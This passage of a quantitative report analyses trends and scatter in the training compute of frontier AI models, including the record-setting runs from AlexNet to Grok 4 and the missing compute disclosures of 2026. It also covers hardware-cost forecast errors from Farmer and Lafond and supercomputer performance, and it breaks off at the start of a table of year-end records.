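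*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts more clustering near the largest model, with about seven models a year within 0.5 OOM of it, 15 within 1 OOM and 21 or 22 within 1.5 OOM, all with wide uncertainty intervals. These counts are close to an even spread over the top 1.5 OOM, and such a spread has a standard deviation of about 0.4 OOM. The counts come from a model of how developers will divide the available compute, based on trends from 2017 to 2023, so they are weaker evidence about scatter than the residuals of actual AI models.

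Scatter may also have changed over time. An R² value can be converted to scatter if releases are evenly spaced, using the height H by which the fitted line rises over the period:

scatter ≈ (H/√12) × √((1 − R²)/R²).

In the 2022 data from Sevilla and colleagues, the trend line rises by 3.7 orders of magnitude (OOM) both from 2010 to 2016 and from 2016 to 2022, but R² falls from 0.55 to 0.33. The scatter around the line therefore grows from about 1.0 to 1.5 OOM. With 20 models in the earlier period and 79 in the later one, the standard error of the difference is roughly 0.2 OOM, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

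The increase in scatter could still come from better coverage of recent small models, and the later period includes the Go systems. Without the models that Sevilla and colleagues classed as large-scale, scatter in the later period is 1.15 OOM, not clearly different from the earlier figure. Epoch's 2024 sample, which has many more models, gives 1.81 OOM for 2010 to 2024, and the refit in *Historical Baseline* implies about 1.85 OOM for all notable models since 2018.

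Scatter may have narrowed at the frontier. *Historical Baseline* reports that models from 2024 to 2026 form a tight group between about 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and suggests that leading companies now have similar compute budgets. Many estimates from those years rely on comparisons between models, which would also produce a tight group. The project had not yet examined residuals by year or by organization.

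Epoch AI found that the shape of the distribution varied greatly between individual years but showed no clear trend over time. Using the 2010 distribution instead of the 2017 one changed its forecasts of the number of models by up to a factor of two. No one appears to have published a formal test for skewness or changing scatter in these residuals. A simple test for changing scatter would be to regress the absolute size of each residual on the model's release date, then repeat the regression with only well-documented models to see whether any trend came from the compute estimates.

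## Following the largest training run from record to record

The size of the largest training run changes only when a developer carries out a larger one, so its distance from a trend line depends partly on how long ago the record was last broken.

### The records since AlexNet

The table follows the record from AlexNet to Grok 4. The residuals are distances from a line through GPT-3 that rises 4.2x a year, Epoch's estimate of frontier growth after the 2018 slowdown:

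log₁₀ C = 23.48 + 0.623 × (years since late May 2020).

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Months since previous row | Line (FLOP) | Residual (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 5 × 10^17 | | 5.1 × 10^18 | −1.00 |
| GNMT | September 2016 | 6.6 × 10^21 | 48 | 1.6 × 10^21 | +0.63 |
| AlphaGo Zero (older estimate) | October 2017 | 2 × 10^23 | 13 | 7.1 × 10^21 | +1.45 |
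| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 31 | 3 × 10^23 | 0 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | October 2021 | 8.6 × 10^23 | 16 | 2.1 × 10^24 | −0.40 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 6 | 4.3 × 10^24 | −0.23 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 11 | 1.7 × 10^25 | +0.10 |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 9 | 4.7 × 10^25 | +0.03 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 14 | 2.6 × 10^26 | +0.24 |
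| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 | 4.6 × 10^26 | +0.03 |

Most of the compute figures come from Epoch AI. The AlexNet figure comes from *Training computation of notable AI systems has doubled every 6 months*, by Giattino and Samborska, which puts Gemini Ultra at 100 million times AlexNet's compute. Epoch names two large language models, Megatron-Turing NLG and PaLM, among the record-breaking systems between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The figures for these two models are operation counts (6ND), based on 530 billion parameters (N) and 270 billion tokens (D) for Megatron-Turing NLG, and 540 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens for PaLM.

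The table leaves out some smaller records, so some waits between records were shorter than shown. The residuals before 2018 also need care, because compute grew faster then and the line is too flat for those years, which is why AlexNet appears so far below it.

From Megatron-Turing NLG onward, every record is within 0.4 OOM of the line, and the typical (root-mean-square) distance is 0.22 OOM, a factor of about 1.7. This is less than half the scatter of 0.5 to 0.8 OOM among recent frontier models. But six models is a small sample, and GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra were in the data Epoch used to estimate the 4.2x rate. The table also excludes low values, because a model has to beat the previous record to appear in it.

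### How a running maximum behaves

The compute of the largest run so far is a running maximum, so it never falls and stays flat until a larger run appears. It therefore looks uneven even when compute across the field grows smoothly. In the invented example below, one model appears every six months and the trend rises by exactly 0.3 OOM each time. All values are base-10 logarithms.

| Half-year | Trend line | New model | Record so far | Record minus line |
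|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 24.3 | 25.0 | 25.0 | +0.7 |
| 3 | 24.6 | 24.2 | 25.0 | +0.4 |
| 4 | 24.9 | 24.9 | 25.0 | +0.1 |
| 5 | 25.2 | 24.8 | 25.0 | −0.2 |
| 6 | 25.5 | 25.6 | 25.6 | +0.1 |

The record jumps tenfold, stays the same for two years and then jumps fourfold. Someone who saw only the record would think growth had stopped after the second model, although the trend never changed.

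Between records, the maximum stays fixed while the trend line rises by 0.62 OOM a year. A record that starts 0.3 OOM above the line is therefore back on it after about six months. If the maximum keeps up with the line over many years, the average jump must equal the line's slope times the average time between records. The table has six jumps from GPT-3 to Grok 4, averaging 0.54 OOM (a factor of 3.4) and occurring about every ten months.

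This affects how we should check forecasts. The residuals in the table describe the days on which a record fell, when the maximum had just jumped. On an average day between GPT-3's release and September 2026, the largest run in the table was 0.35 OOM below the line, or less than half its value. It was above the line only about a tenth of the time. A forecast of the largest known run on a fixed date, such as the end of a year, should therefore be lower than a line drawn through record releases. (The smaller records missing from the table would reduce this correction somewhat.)

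### AlphaGo Zero

The longest wait for a new record after 2016 followed AlphaGo Zero. On the estimates that Alex Lyzhov used in 2021, GPT-3 came 2.61 years later and used only 1.5 times as much compute. The trend line rises by 0.623 × 2.61 = 1.63 OOM in that time, while the record rose by log₁₀ 1.5 = 0.18 OOM. AlphaGo Zero was therefore 1.45 OOM above the line, or 28 times the trend value. At 4.2x a year, the line took 2.3 years to reach AlphaGo Zero's compute, and a model exactly on trend couldn't set a record until about February 2020.

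Google's chatbot Meena may have broken AlphaGo Zero's record for training compute before GPT-3 did. In *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, Lyzhov estimated that training Meena took 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly less than AlphaGo Zero. He assumed that Meena's chips ran at 33% of their peak speed. At 40%, the estimate would be 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and Meena would have held the record for a few months in 2020.

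Epoch AI's current figure for AlphaGo Zero, 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, puts the model 1.04 OOM below the trend line. By that figure, AlphaGo Zero didn't set a record, because GNMT had used ten times as much compute a year earlier.

The lower figure appears to leave out the simulated games from which AlphaGo Zero learned. DeepMind's paper on the system describes a network with about 80 main layers, which it trained on 3.1 million batches of 2,048 board positions. Each layer applies 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 weights at each of the board's 361 points, which makes about 2.13 × 10^8 connections. At six FLOP per connection, training on these positions took

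6 × 80 × (2.13 × 10^8) × (3.1 × 10^6) × 2,048 = 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP,

the same as Epoch's figure. If the older total of 2 × 10^23 is right, playing the games took more than 99% of the compute.

AlphaGo Zero is far above the trend line if we count the compute used to generate its self-play games, and far below it otherwise. Either method is valid, but an analyst has to apply the same one to later models, including reasoning models that generate large amounts of text during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI avoided the problem in 2024 by leaving out both Go systems.

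Sevilla and colleagues found an R² of 0.66 for the records from 2016 to 2022 with the Go systems included, and 0.93 without them. If the records were evenly spaced, the scatter would be about 0.50 OOM with the Go systems and 0.24 OOM without them. The scatter without them is close to the 0.22 OOM for the records after GPT-3.

A high R² can make growth in a series of records look steadier than it is, though. Each value must be higher than the last, so the series will correlate with time even if growth is erratic. The Go systems' effect on the growth rate is also less clear than their effect on R². The paper's text gives a doubling time of one year with them included, but its table gives 8.5 months. The table is more likely to be right, since its fitted line rises from 4 × 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP in about six years, doubling about every nine months.

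### Predicting later records from earlier ones

The table extends Epoch AI's projections from GPT-3 to Grok 4. It uses the 4x to 5x range and the growth rates that Epoch estimated only from models released before GPT-3, which are 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. Epoch made the 4x to 5x projections for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, and the other projections are additional calculations.

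| Model | At 3.2x a year | At 4x to 5x | At 6.9x | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8 × 10^24 | 1 to 3 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Gemini Ultra | 2 × 10^25 | 4 to 8 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4 | 1 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 to 1 × 10^27 | 6 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^26 |

Each estimate falls between the 3.2x and 6.9x projections, but by July 2025 those projections differ by a factor of 50. A forecaster predicting the largest run in June 2020 would naturally have chosen the frontier rate, 6.9x. That forecast would have been three times too high for GPT-4, five times too high for Gemini Ultra and 12 times too high for Grok 4. Almost all of the error comes from the growth rate and compounds every year, as we would expect if frontier growth slowed around 2018 and the data up to 2020 still mostly reflected the earlier pace.

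Grok 4 is a fairer test of the 4x to 5x range, because Epoch recommended the range in 2024, before xAI released the model. Grok 4 came 1.59 years after Gemini Ultra. Over that time, growth of 4.2x a year would multiply compute by 9.8, to 4.9 × 10^26 FLOP, while growth of 5x a year would bring it to 6.5 × 10^26. Grok 4's estimated training compute is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

This is good evidence for the growth rate, but the match is close partly because of when it was checked. By mid-February 2025, the 4.2x forecast had reached 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP, more than five times the record, which was still Gemini Ultra's 5 × 10^25. Then xAI released Grok 3, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.6, though the field had not changed overnight. A forecaster who checks predictions only when a new record appears will miss the long periods when they are too high.

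These projections can't show whether departures from the trend persist, since nearly all the recent records were close to the line anyway.

### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the two Grok models

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 ten days after Grok 3. Epoch AI estimates from benchmark scores that training the model took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a seventh of Epoch's figure for Grok 3 and 0.63 orders of magnitude below the trend line. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 times the true figure.

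The estimate for GPT-4.5 is more likely to be too low than too high. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that many people found the model disappointing, and that an Epoch analyst believed OpenAI thought it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Poor scores for the compute used would pull the estimate down. Epoch AI's note on Claude Opus 4 also groups GPT-4.5 with Grok 3 as "next-generation" models in compute scale, which fits badly with a sevenfold difference in compute between them.

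GPT-4.5 would be on the trend line if its true compute were 4.3 times the estimate, which is within the range of errors in Epoch's test. To match Grok 3, its compute would have to be 7.2 times the estimate, which is outside that range. So GPT-4.5 may well have been on trend, but it probably didn't set a compute record.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, reportedly took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Transformer notes that each earlier GPT model had been roughly two orders of magnitude larger than the one before, and that another such step would have taken 10^27 FLOP, only about twice the 4.2x line's value at the time. If the estimate for GPT-4.5 is right, GPT-5's training compute was at least 0.9 orders of magnitude below the line.

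A choice like this doesn't lower the record, which stays with whoever trained the biggest model before. But it makes a single developer's next model much harder to predict than the record. Epoch AI found that compute for OpenAI's top models grew 5.3x a year up to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 2.5x to 10.2x. For the flagship GPT models alone, the estimate was 10.9x, with an interval of 4.0x to 62.6x. It was based on five models, and extrapolating from them to GPT-5 would have given a very inaccurate answer.

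Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million Nvidia H100 chip-hours to train Grok 4, at a cost of about $490 million. Epoch started from known details of Grok 3's training and assumed how far xAI had scaled up from there. Epoch says the uncertainty is significant and xAI's public statements are often vague.

Grok 4's 246 million H100-hours may correspond to less compute than the estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP. An H100 has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, so at 30% to 50% utilization, those hours would give 2.6 to 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Reaching the estimate would require 57% utilization, which is high for a large run, although 8-bit numbers would double the peak speed and make the estimate easier to reach. Utilization is usually even lower in reinforcement learning, which made up much of Grok 4's training. At 40% utilization overall, Grok 4 would have used 3.5 ×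 10^26 FLOP and been 0.12 OOM below the line instead of 0.03 above it.

The estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4 differ by only 9%, much less than the uncertainty in either estimate, so it is safer to treat them as one nearly tenfold jump in the first half of 2025. Counting them as two records makes the typical jump look smaller, and the typical wait between records shorter, than the evidence supports.

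### The record in 2026

In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. By 22 September, the 4.2x line had reached 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP, about five times the estimate for Grok 4. The record was therefore 0.72 OOM below the line.

Shortfalls this large have happened before. The record was also 0.72 OOM below the line on the day before Grok 3's release, when Gemini Ultra had held the record for 14 months. Just before Megatron-Turing NLG in October 2021, the shortfall was about 0.85 OOM, or slightly less if we count smaller records from that year. If new records arrived at random, on average every ten months, the current one would be at least 14 months old about a quarter of the time, so a wait this long is weak evidence that growth has slowed.

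The trend line through GPT-3 reaches 3.9 × 10^27 FLOP at the end of 2026. Subtracting the average shortfall of 0.35 OOM from that gives about 1.7 × 10^27, a reasonable central forecast for the largest run with a published estimate. Growth of 5x a year from Grok 4 would give 5.4 × 10^27. If Grok 4 is still the record on 31 December, it will be 0.89 OOM below the line, the largest shortfall since GPT-3.

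We can't tell from the published growth rate whether growth has slowed, because the rate may be based on few models from 2026. Epoch AI's November figures, 5x a year and a 10,000-fold rise since 2020, imply a period of 5.7 years. A fit starting in January 2020 would end around September 2025, although rounding in either figure could move that date by several months.

### How missing estimates imitate a stall

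A model can raise the recorded maximum only if someone estimates its compute. Suppose a developer had trained a model exactly on the trend line in May 2026, ten months after Grok 4, with about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. If the developer published no details and Epoch made no estimate, the record would still be Grok 4. If the next model on the trend line appeared ten months later and did have an estimate, the data would show a 20-month stall followed by an elevenfold jump, even though compute had actually risen by a factor of 3.3 in each ten-month period.

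Occasional gaps like this make the series more uneven but don't change its long-run slope. But if developers permanently stop disclosing details, the measured slope will keep falling. The record grew 4.3x a year between GPT-3 and Grok 4. Extending the period to September 2026 without a new record lowers the average to 3.2x, even if the largest actual run has kept growing at the old rate.

Compute estimates are missing mostly for models from the developers most likely to set records. Epoch AI's 2025 list of 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has no compute figure for eight of them, all from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. These eight include the reasoning models o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch doesn't estimate compute for reasoning models from their benchmark scores, because these models use extra compute when they answer questions, which raises their scores.

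GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, has the same problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to years of research and "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", so it could well have been a very large run. But Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed the parameter count. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can count the operations, and an estimate from benchmark scores would be unreliable for this kind of model. The remaining method, estimating from hardware and training time, would need information from OpenAI or from leaks.

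The largest data centers had enough computing capacity for runs on the trend line. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that in December 2025 the largest site could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's in a month, or about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. At that rate, a run of 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP, slightly above the line's value at the end of April 2026, would have taken the whole site about four months. By November, according to Epoch AI, the largest site was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, with the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% utilization, it could complete a run of 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP, the line's value in late November, in about 65 days.

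So a lack of chips doesn't explain the flat record. But the capacity of the largest single data center has grown more slowly than the 4.2x-a-year trend line. Cottier (2026), in *Largest AI Data Center*, found that it has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3x a year. If that continued, developers could stay on the trend line only by training for longer, combining sites or devoting more of each site to a single run.

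Developers may also have chosen to use their chips for something else, as OpenAI seems to have done with GPT-5. A delay to the record holder's next model can also lengthen the flat period by months, even if nothing changes in the rest of the field. R&D World reported that xAI planned to launch Grok 5 by the end of 2025 but missed that date.

The public data can't yet distinguish between these explanations. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* charts the running maximum month by month from Epoch's data and warns that recent months may be revised. A late estimate for a model from early 2026, for example, could raise the maximum for every month after its release.

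In the meantime, an analyst would do better to enter models without estimates as ranges than to count each flat month as a new observation of zero growth. For o3, for example, the lower limit could be 10^25 FLOP, which Epoch believes it exceeded, and the upper limit could be the most compute OpenAI's hardware allowed. For most of 2026's closed models, the ranges would be wide enough to allow for either a record on the trend line or no record at all.

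## Measuring year-to-year volatility in computer hardware

Too few training runs have set compute records since 2018 to show whether departures from the trend fade or persist. Older technologies have longer histories. Data on transistor costs, for example, cover 38 years. Farmer and Lafond (2015) used such histories in *How predictable is technological progress?* to forecast the costs of 53 technologies and measure the forecast errors.

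### Shocks that fade and shocks that last

The traditional way to fit exponential improvement is a regression on time,

y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t),

where y is the natural logarithm of a technology's cost, μ is its average yearly change (negative if the cost is falling) and e(t) is that year's shock. This is the trend-stationary model. Each shock affects only the year in which it occurs, so if a product costs 30% more than the line predicts this year, we should expect next year's cost to be back on the line.

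The alternative is a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t).

This year's cost now starts from last year's cost, including any shock that affected it. Tracing the series back to its start gives

y(t) = y(0) + μt + n(1) + n(2) + … + n(t),

so every past shock is still there. A product that costs 30% too much this year will, on average, cost 30% more than the old line predicts next year and ten years from now.

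In principle, we can use the yearly changes to tell which model is right. If shocks fade, an unusually high cost this year makes an unusually large fall likely next year, and successive changes have a correlation of −0.5. In the simple random walk, they are uncorrelated. But many technologies have only 10 to 20 years of data, which is too little for the standard tests to work well. Farmer and Lafond preferred the random walk mainly because it forecast better on average, especially over short periods.

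### Estimating the average change and K

The random walk has two parameters, the average change μ and the year-to-year volatility K. An example with five years of costs for an invented product shows how to estimate them.

| Year | Cost | Natural log | Change | Change minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | 4.61 | | |
| 2 | $60 | 4.09 | −0.51 | −0.04 |
| 3 | $45 | 3.81 | −0.29 | +0.19 |
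| 4 | $20 | 3.00 | −0.81 | −0.34 |
| 5 | $15 | 2.71 | −0.29 | +0.19 |

Five costs give four changes, so m = 4. The average change is

μ = (2.71 − 4.61) / 4 = −0.47,

which means the cost falls by about 38% a year. Only the first and last costs affect this estimate, because the ones in between cancel out. An unusual cost in either of those years therefore has a large effect.

To get K, we square the numbers in the last column, add them, divide by m − 1 and take the square root:

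K = √(0.184 / 3) = 0.25.

A typical year's change therefore differs from the average by a factor of e^0.25, or about 1.3. We can calculate K for any series, including one in which shocks fade, so a value of K doesn't by itself show that shocks last.

### How forecast errors grow

To forecast the log cost τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond start from the latest value and add τ times the estimated average change. If the shocks are independent and normally distributed, the variance of the forecast error is

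K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from future shocks. Each year adds a shock with variance K², so after τ years the shocks contribute τK². The second term comes from uncertainty about the average change. An average of m past changes has variance K²/m. Forecasting τ years ahead multiplies any error in that average by τ, and therefore its variance by τ², which gives τ²K²/m.

For the invented product, the standard deviation of the forecast error is 0.28 after one year and 0.70 after four. An error of 0.70 is a factor of two in cost. The two terms are equal at four years because the forecast then covers as many years as the data. In longer forecasts, uncertainty about the average change is the larger source of error.

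The formula assumes that we know K, but an estimate of K from only a few changes can easily be too low. Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom allows for this by giving large errors a higher probability than the normal distribution does. The central forecast for the invented product's sixth year is about $9.30. The normal distribution gives a 95% range of $5.40 to $16, while Student's distribution gives $3.90 to $22.50. The wider range allows for a substantial price rise even after four years of steep falls.

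Real forecast errors were larger than even this formula predicts. Mean squared errors were about twice as large as expected, and Farmer and Lafond found that they could match them by letting part of each shock carry over into the following year's change:

y(t) − y(t−1) = μ + v(t) + θv(t−1).

The best match was θ = 0.63, which implies a correlation of θ/(1 + θ²), or about 0.45, between successive changes. A year of unusually fast progress therefore tends to be followed by another. Over long periods, this correlation multiplies the variance of the forecast error by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²), or 1.9, and the standard deviation by about 1.4.

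### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies, including chemicals, energy sources, household goods, foods and computer hardware. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each one, they took six consecutive years of costs, estimated μ and K from the five year-to-year changes, and forecast every later year in the series. They then moved forward a year and repeated the process. This produced 6,391 forecasts of costs up to 20 years ahead.

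These forecasts are far from independent, because they reuse many of the same years. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond simulated thousands of artificial data sets that matched the real one in the number and length of series, made the same forecasts in each, and checked whether the real errors were within the simulated range. With θ = 0.63, the errors grew over time roughly as the model predicts and followed Student's t-distribution closely. Progress was slightly slower than forecast over long periods, but the bias wasn't significant for forecasts of up to 11 years.

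The number of possible forecasts rises roughly with the square of a series' length, so long series count for much more than short ones. Based on the published lengths, US milk accounts for 1,270 of the 6,391 forecasts, while transistors, memory chips, hard disks and laser diodes together account for 1,013. The test therefore reflects computer hardware less than it may seem to. But Farmer and Lafond got similar results when they weighted each technology equally, and when they removed a random half of the technologies.

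Farmer and Lafond also considered heavy-tailed shocks, which make extreme years more common than under a normal distribution. In simulations, these shocks increased forecast errors mostly over short periods, whereas the real errors were too large over long periods as well. They concluded that there was little evidence for heavy tails. Their conclusion comes from pooled forecast errors, so it doesn't rule out occasional extreme years in one technology.

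The value of θ is less certain. When Farmer and Lafond estimated it separately for each technology, the average was about 0.25, which was too low in the simulations to explain the errors. Many of the data are yearly averages, and averaging a continuous random walk over each year creates enough correlation to give a θ of about 0.27. This could account for the direct estimates but not for 0.63. The higher value may partly compensate for something the model leaves out, such as changes in a technology's rate of progress.

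Farmer and Lafond also left eight technologies out of the average because the estimates of θ for these technologies were almost exactly 1 or −1, which they took as a sign of a poor fit. Five of the eight, none of them computer hardware, were at −1, the value that a series with fading shocks would produce. Estimates from short series often end up at 1 or −1 by chance, so this isn't strong evidence for fading shocks, but a few of the technologies might fit the regression model better. Farmer and Lafond said that the series were too short to tell whether their model was correctly specified, and that θ probably varies between technologies.

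### The hardware figures

The table gives Farmer and Lafond's estimates for the four kinds of computer hardware in their data and for DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology there. DRAM is the main working memory in computers. The percentages and the conversion of K to orders of magnitude are calculations added to their estimates.

| Technology | Years of data | Annual decline in log cost | Annual fall in cost | K | K in OOM |
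|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | 0.50 | 39% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| DRAM | 37 | 0.45 | 36% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Hard disks | 20 | 0.58 | 44% | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Laser diodes | 13 | 0.36 | 30% | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 0.84 | 57% | 0.83 | 0.36 |

A typical year's cost change differs from the average by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 for hardware and 2.3 for DNA sequencing. The estimates of K are quite uncertain because the series are short. If changes are independent and roughly normal, its standard error is about 0.03 for transistors and 0.06 for laser diodes, so the difference between those two could easily be chance. DRAM does appear more volatile than transistors.

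Even modest volatility adds up over a decade. At the average rate, transistor costs would fall by a factor of about 150 in ten years. The error formula gives that forecast a standard deviation of 0.86 in the natural log of cost, or a factor of 2.4 in either direction. With θ = 0.63, the factor rises to 3.2.

The wider range may be too cautious for hardware. The separate estimates of θ are 0.19 for transistors, 0.14 for DRAM, −0.15 for hard disks and 0.37 for laser diodes. The first two come from the longest hardware series and have standard errors of roughly 0.16, so both are well below the common value of 0.63. The range for a single hardware series of this length is worth calculating twice, once with the common value and once with the series' own estimate.

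### Faster technologies are more volatile

K tends to be higher for technologies that improve faster. Farmer and Lafond fitted a straight line to the 53 technologies and obtained

K = 0.02 + 0.76 × (annual decline in log cost),

with an R² of 0.87. They also fitted a line to the logarithms of both quantities, which gives

K = 0.51 × (annual decline in log cost)^0.72,

with an R² of 0.73. The two R² values aren't directly comparable, because one measures the fit to K and the other the fit to its logarithm.

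The two fits are similar for slow technologies but diverge for fast ones. At the rate of change for transistors, they give volatilities of 0.40 and 0.31, both above the measured 0.24. At the rate for DNA sequencing, they give 0.66 and 0.45, both well below the measured 0.83. Training compute changes faster still, so applying either fit to it would mean extrapolating beyond the data, where the choice of formula matters even more.

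The straight line also depends heavily on DNA sequencing. Refitting the line to the rounded estimates for all 53 technologies reproduces the published result, but leaving out DNA sequencing gives K = 0.03 + 0.57 × (annual decline in log cost), with an R² of 0.81. Including this one technology, which has 13 years of data, therefore raises the slope by a third. The relation remains without it, but the four hardware series show no relation among themselves. Most of the evidence comes from comparing those four with 48 technologies whose log costs fell much more slowly, by at most about 0.12 a year.

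The selection of technologies also strengthens the relation. Farmer and Lafond dropped technologies without a significant fall in cost, and a slow technology can pass that test only if its K is low. With 15 years of data, K can be at most about 2.8 times the annual decline for a technology to pass. They excluded US corn, for example, which had a decline of only 0.02 and a K of 0.17, nearly five times what the straight line predicts. Selection can explain why the sample has few slow, volatile technologies, but not why it has no fast, steady ones, since those would have passed the test easily.

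Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect the relation in advance. They suggested that investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that faster progress may amplify fluctuations. Another possibility is that progress comes in separate steps at random times. K would then rise with the square root of the rate of progress if faster technologies had more frequent steps of the same size, and in direct proportion to the rate if they had larger steps at the same frequency. The exponent of 0.72, with a standard error of 0.06, is between the values of 0.5 and 1 that these two cases imply.

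### Whether production explains the volatility

Some of the volatility in costs might come from changes in how much manufacturers produce. According to Wright's law, also called the experience curve, the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Costs should therefore fall more in years when cumulative production grows faster.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested this on 51 of the same technologies. (They had no production data for DNA sequencing and dropped electric ranges because production hadn't grown.) They replaced the constant average change with one proportional to that year's growth in cumulative production:

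y(t) − y(t−1) = ω[x(t) − x(t−1)] + η(t),

where x is the natural log of cumulative production, ω measures how strongly costs respond to it and η(t) is the remaining shock. They gave the forecasts the actual future production figures, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. Even so, the forecasts were only slightly better than those from the random walk.

For computer hardware, production explains almost none of the year-to-year variation.

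| Technology | K | Standard deviation of shocks after allowing for production |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.240 | 0.226 |
| DRAM | 0.383 | 0.380 |
| Hard disks | 0.314 | 0.364 |
| Laser diodes | 0.202 | 0.227 |

For hard disks and laser diodes, allowing for production makes the fit worse. This can happen because the production model has no constant term, so it predicts no change in cost in a year when cumulative production doesn't grow.

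Lafond and colleagues explain why the two methods give such similar results. Cumulative production adds up all past output, which smooths out good and bad years. If production grows by about 10% a year, cumulative production is less than a quarter as volatile as annual production. It therefore grows at a nearly constant rate over time, and a model based on it can't explain why costs fell quickly in one year and slowly in the next. Wright's law could still be useful for judging a policy that greatly increases production, if more production causes lower costs.

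The laser diode figures also show how sensitive K is to a single year in a short series. This data set has one year fewer than the earlier one, and K is 0.20 instead of 0.29, while the average decline is 0.29 instead of 0.36. These differences imply that costs fell to about a third of their previous level in the missing year.

Lafond and colleagues took most of their series from earlier research on experience curves, and they warn that this probably makes the sample unrepresentative. Researchers are more likely to have published a curve for a product whose cost fell steadily than for one whose cost moved erratically, so typical volatility could be higher than in these data. On the other hand, some of the series record prices instead of production costs, and market conditions can move prices from year to year even when the technology is improving steadily.

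### Supercomputers

Data on supercomputers provide a time series of performance instead of cost. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) collected data on systems suited to training AI models. It fitted a trend to 57 systems that began operating between January 2019 and March 2025 and ranked among the ten fastest at the time. Their performance grew 2.54x a year, with a 90% interval of 2.35x to 2.74x.

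We can estimate the scatter from that interval with the standard-error formula used earlier for AI models. If the systems were evenly spaced over the period, the scatter was about 0.27 OOM, a factor of 1.9. To calculate K, which is a different measure, we would need the performance of the fastest system in each year.

The fastest system's performance grew much less smoothly than the top-ten trend. Summit, a US government machine, led in January 2019, and xAI's Colossus led in March 2025 with over 50 times its performance, which is growth of only about 1.9x a year. Several large systems from 2017 and 2018 were well above the later trend. Pilz and colleagues couldn't tell whether these systems really remained the largest until 2021 or their data was missing larger ones. If Colossus was on the trend line, Summit had about five times the performance the trend predicts. The leading machine's performance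 would then have stayed flat for at least two years before rising quickly, which would make K large even though the top ten as a group grew steadily.

Missing data and approximate dates make any estimate of K for these systems unreliable. The data set covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so finding one more large machine could change which system ranks as the largest for several years. Pilz and colleagues also often had to date a system by the first report that it existed. With growth of 2.54x a year, a three-month error in the date shifts a system by 0.23 natural-log units relative to the trend, which is almost as large as K for transistors.

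A better source for K would be the Top500, which has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers on a standard benchmark since the early 1990s. *Green HPC* (Benhari, Trystram and colleagues, 2024) found that performance had doubled every 1.87 years on average, or grown 1.45x a year, but that growth later slowed to nearly the two-year doubling of Moore's law. An analyst would therefore need to subtract a separate average growth rate for each period, as with the break in training compute around 2010.

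A supercomputer's performance also depends on its budget, whereas the transistor and DRAM series measure the cost of a fixed amount of hardware. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of leading systems grew 1.92x a year, so much of the growth in performance came from higher spending. If yearly changes in spending and in performance per dollar are unrelated, their variances add. If K were 0.3 for each, K for total performance would be √(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.42. The transistor and DRAM figures could therefore be too low for any series that also depends on budgets, including the compute of the largest training run.

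## Testing whether training compute behaves like computer hardware

Recent frontier models have a scatter of 0.5 to 0.8 OOM, or 1.2 to 1.8 in natural-log units, while transistor costs have a K of 0.24. These figures are not directly comparable, because the scatter is measured across dozens of models from different developers, whereas the transistor series has a single value for each year. Their ratio therefore doesn't show that training compute is five to eight times as volatile as transistor costs. The hardware equivalent of the scatter would be the spread of prices among all the chips on sale in one month. A fair comparison needs a compute series with one value a year.

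### The record at the end of each year

The simplest such series is the compute used by the largest known training run as of the end of each year. It starts in 2016 because earlier years would include the faster growth of the early 2010s.

| End of | Largest known run | FLOP | Log₁₀ | Change (OOM) | Change minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | GNMT | 6.6 × 10^21 | 21.82 | | |
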